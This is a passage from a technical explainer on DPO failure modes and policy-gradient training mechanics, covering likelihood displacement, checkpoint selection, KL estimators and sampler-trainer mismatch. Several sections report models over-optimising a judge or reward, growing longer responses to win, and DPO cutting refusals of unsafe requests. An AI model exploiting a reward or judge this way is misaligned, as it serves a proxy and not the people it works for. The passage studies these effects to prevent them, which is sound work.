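In result 2, the chosen response has become about 150 times more likely, as intended. In result 1, it has become about 7 times less likely, and the loss has improved only because the rejected response's probability fell much further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) named this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

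Researchers had earlier attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten prompts.

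The cause is how the network computes its scores. It turns the text so far into a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose tokens have two-dimensional vectors whose first number measures negation, with "No" at (1, 0.2), "Never" at (1.5, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.2). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (−0.5, 0.2). Adding that vector to the text vector changes the score of "No" by −0.46, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +0.54. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both, because the subtraction removed most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, including their shared meaning.

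For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Let H_w be the sum of the network's text vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset without any training. They took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, did not predict the losses.

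The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when refusals are marked as preferred. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

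However, a fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that some decline is expected when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has taught the reference model to write responses like the chosen ones, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This log-ratio starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In their experiments, the win rate first rose as chosen responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following. It is most dangerous where few responses are acceptable, as with refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM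 Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics and cites several papers in which DPO reduced scores on mathematics and reasoning.

### Where the lost probability goes

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an example with three responses to show how far the probability can stray. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the loss is

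$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

which is zero whenever b is zero. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has ever judged the third response. PPO could not arrive at this policy. Its ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response that starts at zero stays there.

Two features of real training weaken this argument. The first is that training is finite. At β = 0.1, even a loss of 0.1 requires the second response to be about 6 billion times less likely than the first, so a run stops long before b reaches zero. The path from the reference model therefore matters more than the set of possible minima. If each response had its own independent score, each step would raise the first score, lower the second by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. The chosen response could only become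 more likely, and the third would stay at zero. Displacement therefore depends on responses sharing parameters, as they do in every neural network.

The second is that a softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gives the third response one chance in a million, PPO can also end up favouring it. At β = 0.1, a reward model that overrated the third response by about 1.5 points would make it nine times as likely as the first under the ideal PPO policy. Xu and colleagues' proof that DPO has solutions PPO lacks depends on the probability being exactly zero, so for real models the difference is one of degree. PPO samples from the policy, so a response that becomes common will turn up among the rollouts and receive a score and a KL penalty, whereas offline DPO never evaluates it.

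Small experiments support the weaker claim. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes, but PPO's explicit KL penalty kept the probability of such responses low. In their scaling-law paper, Rafailov and colleagues ran a test with a single preference between two paths through a small tree. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data.

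Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. This condition is likely to hold, given how many responses are possible. The loss therefore permits displacement, a fall in the probability of the dataset's responses, but the proof describes an ideal optimum and doesn't establish how much displacement will occur in a given run.

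Another mechanism explains why the lost probability often goes to text that was already likely. When training pushes down a token, the softmax gradient raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a large step pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002, so only the most likely token has gained. After the two responses in a pair diverge, training pushes down the rejected response's tokens in contexts where the chosen response provides no opposing push. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the most likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue.

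### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy is to remove the pairs that cause it. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. If people labelled the data, discarding at least 85% of it wastes much of their work. A less wasteful rule for safety data is to pair a refusal with a non-refusal, because most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on human-labelled pairs of responses from a varied set of models also avoided the problem.

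Another option is to add a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w | x), which raises the loss when the chosen response's probability falls. In result 1 above, the DPO loss fell by 0.38 while the chosen log-probability fell by 2. With λ above 0.19, that change would have raised the total loss. In Razin and colleagues' tests, such a term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely suppressed the fall in chosen probabilities, though its experiments included no run without the term for comparison.

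Another option is to change the loss itself. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a different measure and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to the original β divided by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. At β = 0.1, a fall of 2 in a response's log-probability changes its term in the loss by 1.48, compared with 0.2 in DPO. Small declines in the chosen response's probability therefore raise the loss much more than in DPO, and small declines in the rejected response's probability are enough to bring the loss down. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a summarisation dataset, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

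### Deciding when to stop

Over-optimisation was a known problem in reinforcement learning before DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained a second to imitate it. They measured how the first model's score changed as they optimised a policy against the second. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

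In their scaling-law experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after 25% of the data and got worse for the rest of the epoch. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately.

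The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models fitted these results too. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the win rate follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The rise and fall are therefore better established than the exact shape.

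Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. The only reliable way to choose a checkpoint is to save several within each epoch, generate responses to held-out prompts and have people or a strong model judge them. Ten checkpoints and 500 prompts require 5,000 responses, far fewer than an online run needs.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, looked for a fix within the loss. Near the start of training, one part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, but only if the responses come from the current policy. As the policy moves away from the model that wrote the data, the penalty stops working. They correct for this by multiplying each pair's loss by

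$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with a cap on w to stop a few pairs from dominating. In result 1 above, the log-ratios are −2 and −12, so w is exp(−14), or less than one in a million, and the pair has practically dropped out of training. The method thus works as automatic early stopping for each pair, though it does nothing to restore a chosen response that has already fallen.

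On summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model and a low β of 0.01, the weighted version kept improving or held steady over two epochs. Most of the alternatives, including DPO with an added supervised term, peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the weighted version scored 6.33%, above DPO's 5.81% but below the 6.85% of χ-PO, which strengthens the penalty with a χ² term. These gains are modest, and careful checkpoint selection alone might achieve part of them.

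### Length and wrong labels

DPO often makes responses longer, because human judges tend to prefer longer responses and the loss makes this pattern easy to learn. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so shifting a 400-token response's log-probability by 10 takes an average change of only 0.025 per token, compared with 0.2 for a 50-token response. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses kept growing during training after the win rate had stopped improving. They also found that length alone explained more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference model. They interpret this to mean that a model with little capacity or little room to move learns the simplest available feature first.

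A length penalty raised length-corrected win rates, but the models still over-optimised. In the dialogue experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with a length penalty did slightly better than plain DPO according to a reward model (83.9% against 81.8%) but much worse according to GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%). Judges can be biased by length, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference reflects quality.

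Wrong labels do more damage as training goes on, because the gradient's weight is larger for pairs that the policy ranks against their label. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and the policy has learned the true order of every pair, with a gap of 3. Correctly labelled pairs then have a weight of 0.05 and wrongly labelled ones 0.95, so the wrong 5% have about as much total weight as the correct 95%. A network with enough capacity can eventually memorise the wrong labels, which is another reason to stop early.

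The loss can allow for labelling errors if their rate is roughly known. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, one can minimise 0.9 times the loss for the recorded order plus 0.1 times the loss for the opposite order. The loss for a pair is then lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary DPO and a single label per pair, a wider gap always lowers the loss.

### Variants of the loss

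Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO. Four come up most often.

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with (gap − 1)², so a gap above 1 costs as much as one equally far below it. In the scaling-law experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and over-optimised less. It does not prevent displacement, since result 1 above already has the ideal gap of 1.
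- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of good or bad, and the loss compares its implicit reward with an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, which reduces the advantage of length. It also requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin.
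- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also drops the reference model, and merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training. It adds to the supervised loss a term that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one.

SimPO and ORPO save memory and computation by dropping the reference model, but they also lose the explicit measure of how far the policy has moved. A low learning rate and early stopping then have to limit that movement.

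### What to log

Most DPO trainers report the loss, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. All three can improve while the model gets worse, so training logs should also show the chosen and rejected log-ratios as separate curves, for both training and held-out pairs, along with the distribution of the weights.

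The remaining quantities require generated text, so the policy should answer a fixed set of held-out prompts at each checkpoint. One can then measure the average length of the responses, the win rate and any behaviour that must not decline, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering mathematics questions correctly. The average log-ratio of these responses estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. Computing it requires running the reference model, because the stored log-probabilities cover only the responses in the dataset.

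| Failure | Stored pairs | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the set-up | Loss at the first step differs from 0.693 | No change yet |
| Harmful displacement | Gap widens while the chosen log-ratio falls steadily | Refusal rate or share of correct answers drops |
| Over-optimisation | Loss and accuracy keep improving | KL divergence rises and the win rate falls from its peak |
| Length bias | Implicit reward rises with response length | Responses get longer without a better length-corrected win rate |
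| Memorised wrong labels | Training accuracy nears 100% while held-out accuracy stalls or falls | Win rate stalls or falls |
| β too low or learning rate too high | Both log-ratios fall sharply in the first few hundred steps | KL divergence jumps and text becomes repetitive |

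## Running policy gradient training

In a policy gradient run, a bad update degrades the data for the next one, because the updated policy generates the next batch of responses. A run can seem stable for hundreds of steps and then collapse within a few dozen. The basic algorithm takes only a few lines, and most of the engineering around it is meant to keep training stable.

### One update

A typical update has six steps.

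1. The sampler, a program built for fast text generation, takes a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each.
2. A reward model, a judge or a checking program scores every response.
3. The trainer turns the scores into advantages.
4. The reference model computes the log-probabilities of the same tokens for the KL penalty.
5. The trainer updates the policy.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the sampler.

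Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model with policy gradient. Each step sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts, and another language model graded the 1,024 rollouts. The sampler, judge and trainer would have been idle much of the time if they had taken turns, so the researchers ran all three at once. They also delayed the sampler's new weights, which made every rollout exactly three updates old.

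Each update uses two older versions of the policy, which Lambert warns against confusing. The KL penalty keeps the current policy close to the reference model, while the denominator of the importance ratio comes from the sampling policy, the version that generated the current rollouts.

### The REINFORCE gradient

REINFORCE uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to write the gradient of the average reward as an average over samples:

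$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A program estimates the right-hand side by multiplying each rollout's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and averaging the products. Z(x) doesn't appear because it doesn't depend on the policy.

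Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward adds a term whose average is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

To see the effect on variance, suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of solving a problem, and currently succeeds 25% of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure.

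| Reward for success, failure | Baseline | Gradient from a success | Gradient from a failure | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | None | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 11, 10 | None | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 | 21.7 |
| 11, 10 | 10.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which response is better, but without a baseline it multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by about 200. This is a practical problem because reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point. A baseline far from the typical reward would also inflate the variance. The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged fails if the baseline depends on the response being scored.

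### PPO, RLOO and GRPO on eight rollouts

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem and two are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting a baseline from its reward. The baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, each correct response has a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of +0.86, while each incorrect one has a baseline of 2/7 and an advantage of −0.29.

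GRPO subtracts the average of all eight rewards, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.433, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Including a rollout's own reward in the average slightly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the rollout it is applied to, but without the division this would only shrink the average gradient by an eighth. The division matters more because it changes how much weight each prompt gets.

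| Correct out of 8 | RLOO, correct | RLOO, incorrect | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.29 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

A group in which all rollouts score the same provides no reward gradient, though a KL penalty still acts on it. (If all eight answers are correct, the zeros in the last row apply to correct responses.) If a reward model instead gives eight almost identical responses scores between 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO scales those tiny differences up to the size of those between real successes and failures, and the policy learns from noise.

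RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, using a value network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose that in one of the failed rollouts the prediction starts at 0.25, rises to 0.60 after a correct set-up and drops to 0.05 after an arithmetic slip. The changes in the prediction give the set-up an advantage of +0.35 and the slip −0.55, whereas GRPO gives both −0.58.

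PPO usually blends these one-step changes with the actual outcome, a method known as generalised advantage estimation. With V as the prediction and r as the reward at each token,

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the next change in the prediction. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the current prediction, which is −0.25 for the set-up and −0.60 for the slip. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical value for λ.

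### Limiting the size of an update

Generating rollouts is slow, so PPO usually takes two to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy differs from the one that wrote the data. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio ρ, the token's probability now divided by its probability at sampling, and clips the result:

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

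When PPO's clipping parameter ε is 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. Clipping has no effect on the first step because the probabilities haven't changed yet. GRPO uses the same clipping, but RLOO normally doesn't.

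The clipping limit is relative to a token's old probability, so rare tokens can gain only a little probability in each update. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.012, even if it began the only correct solution in the batch. CISPO, a variant that Lambert describes, clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the log-probability gradient, so every token keeps contributing. The upper limit can be looser than the lower one to encourage exploration.

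Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the response. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the response's ratio is 1.0016. This keeps a single token with an extreme ratio from dominating the update, but GSPO also can't weight or clip that token separately from the rest of the response.

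Clipping isn't always necessary. Samuel and colleagues used a plain REINFORCE-style loss with GRPO's advantages on rollouts three updates old, and found no benefit in anything more complicated. They did change how the loss averages over tokens. GRPO divides each response's loss by that response's length, so each token in a 1,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token failure. They divided by the total length of all responses to the prompt instead, which removes this difference.

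### Estimating the KL penalty

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the rollouts, and two estimators are in common use. For each token, with q as its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy,

$$K1 = -\log q, \qquad K3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

Both are right on average. K1 can be negative for a single token, but K3 can't.

Suppose that at one position the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true KL divergence is 0.226. The K1 estimate is 0.405 if the policy samples A and −1.386 if it samples B, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The K3 estimate is 0.072 or 1.614, with a standard deviation of 0.46. K3 is slightly less noisy here, but if the policy gave B a probability of only 0.001, sampling B would produce a K3 estimate of 393 and a K1 estimate of −6.

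The trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong average gradient. The full gradient includes both the change in the estimate and the change in how often the policy writes each response, but each placement captures only one of these. For the example above, the average gradients with respect to the log-odds of A are as follows.

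| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | +0.161 | Moves towards the reference model |
| K1 in the reward | +0.161 | The same |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Adds only noise |
| K3 in the reward | −0.139 | Moves away from the reference model |
| K3 in the loss | +0.300 | Moves towards it, with a different strength |

Using the K3 KL estimator in the reward pushes training in the wrong direction because it penalises B by 1.614 and A by 0.072. Training therefore makes B rarer, although the policy already produces B less often than the reference model does.

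Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss was unstable in many runs. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, was stable because its gradient at each position is that of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. K1 in the reward was also stable and scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative gains over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. K1 in the reward is the better default, at least for tasks with checkable answers like the ones they used.

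The noise in K1 comes partly from looking at one sampled token when the model has computed probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. At each position of a sampled response they compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions,

$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

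and add up the results. In the two-token example this gives 0.226 every time. Over a whole response some noise remains, because the sum depends on which text the policy happened to write, but replacing a sampled value by its exact average can't increase the variance. The estimate stays unbiased and is never negative.

In a test on a small model trained to write positive film reviews, the true divergence was 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the exact sum and 0.16 for K1, so switching to the exact sum reduced the noise about as much as doubling the number of rollouts. K3 had an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, which the paper attributes to numerical problems. However, the test computed K3 from the probability of the whole response, while GRPO computes it token by token, where the ratios are far less extreme. In a further comparison, 18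 models were trained with each of the exact sum and K1, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence had used the exact sum.

The sum adds little arithmetic, and Samuel and colleagues report negligible overhead. But it requires both models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, so a routine that saves memory by never storing those scores must also compute the sum. Adding the sum to the loss and differentiating it gives a gradient that omits the effect of early tokens on which text comes later. The gradient formula that Amini and colleagues derive includes this effect.

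### Small batches and unscaled advantages

In 2024 many researchers found that PPO did badly on academic benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues investigated why. They trained CodeLlama-34B on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, starting from a basic PPO with batches of 64 and adding one change at a time. The APPS columns show pass@5, the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, and the last column shows the percentage solved within 1,000.

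| | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

On the introductory problems in APPS, basic PPO more than halved the score. Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, reversed nearly all of the drop. The raw advantages could be large and uneven because the reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise.

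Larger batches help because the noise in the gradient falls with the square root of the number of rollouts. Small batches work even worse when successes are rare. If 5% of rollouts succeed, a batch of 64 averages about three successes, and about one batch in 27 has none.

The last change replaced the frozen reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy. This lets the policy drift further over a long run, which is reasonable when test cases supply the reward. I expect it to be riskier with a learned reward model, because it removes a fixed limit on drift.

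Xu and colleagues call larger batches the most significant improvement, but on introductory problems normalisation accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points gained. Since they added the changes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would have helped alone. The changes also made less difference in dialogue, where basic PPO raised the score given by an independent reward model from 0.532 to 0.706, and adding all three changes raised it only to 0.718.

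### The value network

A value network that predicts badly assigns the wrong credit to tokens. At λ = 0.95, the final change in prediction has a weight of only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, in the credit for a token 100 positions before the end. Credit for early tokens in a long response therefore depends almost entirely on the network's predictions. If those predictions are wrong, λ = 0.95 lowers the noise but moves the policy in the wrong direction.

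Raising λ to 1 makes the actual reward reach every token but adds noise. Starting the value network from the reward model's weights improves its early predictions. RLOO and GRPO remove the value network and use one advantage for the whole response. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the value network in their ablation, so it isn't clear how much it contributed to basic PPO's problems.

### Stale rollouts

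Shah and colleagues tested out-of-date rollouts by training a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which is roughly the number of updates the sampler may lag behind. Training was unstable without a KL penalty. A small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilised it when they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The other two combinations failed, as they had with fresh rollouts. A run that needs no KL penalty on fresh data may therefore need one once training is asynchronous.

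The KL penalty also limits improvement over a long training run. In earlier work, resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals made up for this.

Limiting the lag itself is safer. In the Norwegian run, the sampler waited for the longest response in each batch, which left some machines idle but fixed the lag at three updates. Waiting also avoids a bias in asynchronous systems, which tend to receive short responses first and so train more on problems with short answers.

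### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even fresh rollouts can be off-policy, because the sampler and the trainer are separate programs that compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Samplers also often store intermediate results at even lower precision to gain speed (Li, Xu et al., 2025, *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*).

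The gaps between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities are tiny for one token but can add up over a response. If the sampler's log-probability is 0.001 higher at every token, the difference over 4,000 tokens is 4, and the response is exp(4) ≈ 55 times as likely under the sampler as under the trainer. Over 16,384 tokens, the ratio is about 13 million. Gaps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a ratio within about 7% of 1 over 4,000 tokens.

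The gaps don't cancel, because the sampler generates the tokens, and those it gives a higher probability than the trainer does turn up more often in the rollouts. The average gap per sampled token is the KL divergence from the sampler to the trainer, which can't be negative.

The textbook correction multiplies each rollout's gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the example, a typical rollout would get a weight of 1/55. The average weight has to be 1, so a few unusual rollouts would determine almost all of the update. Truncated importance sampling corrects each token separately and caps the ratio, often at 2. This leaves some bias but prevents any one token from dominating the update.

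### Rare tokens

Li and colleagues argue that most of the problems caused by rounding come from improbable tokens. If rounding changes each token's score by at most ε, a token's log-probability changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p), where p is its probability. This bound is close to zero for a highly probable token and close to 2ε for an improbable one.

They therefore remove, in both the sampler and the trainer, every token that is less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely token at that position. If this removes a millionth of the probability at each position, the average reward for 16,384-token responses can change by at most 1.6% of the maximum reward.

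Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed early in training with plain RLOO, as the divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply. Truncated importance sampling reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Pruning kept the divergence stable, and combining it with a rule that discards data with extreme ratios raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition to 26.55% above plain RLOO's best.

The result is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain it. The bound is already at 99% of its maximum at a probability of 0.01, so it doesn't justify removing only tokens that are thousands of times rarer. Pruning may work partly because a very improbable token can derail a long solution, whether or not the two programs agree on its probability. The evidence also comes from a single model.

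### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks (experts). A rounding error can change which experts the router picks, and so change everything computed afterwards. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In a dense model, the gaps between the training and inference programs stayed near the level of rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, most gaps were just as small, but a few were huge, and these became more common as the two programs disagreed about experts in more layers.

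Routing replay addresses the cause by recording which experts the sampler chose and making the trainer use the same ones. Yu and colleagues describe it but left it out of their comparison. They compared ways to correct the ratio and a switch to FP16, a number format with finer rounding than bfloat16. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

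| | Effect on the ratio | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | Treats it as 1 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | No limit | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated importance sampling | Caps it at a fixed value | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | Drops tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | Averages it over the response | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
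| FP16 | Shrinks the rounding error | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Caps it more tightly for confident tokens | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Finer rounding gained less than 0.3 points on each of these models, which makes sense if routing causes the largest gaps. It may help more on dense models, where rounding is the main source of disagreement. GSPO helped two models and eliminated the benefit of training on the third.

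Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling. They measure the disagreement between the programs as a gap in log-odds, which has about the same spread for likely and unlikely tokens. If the odds differ by a factor of 3, the importance ratio is 2.8 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 cuts the first ratio but not the second, although the programs disagree equally about both tokens. Their cap is 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This gives 3.07 for the first token and 1.023 for the second, so it cuts neither ratio.

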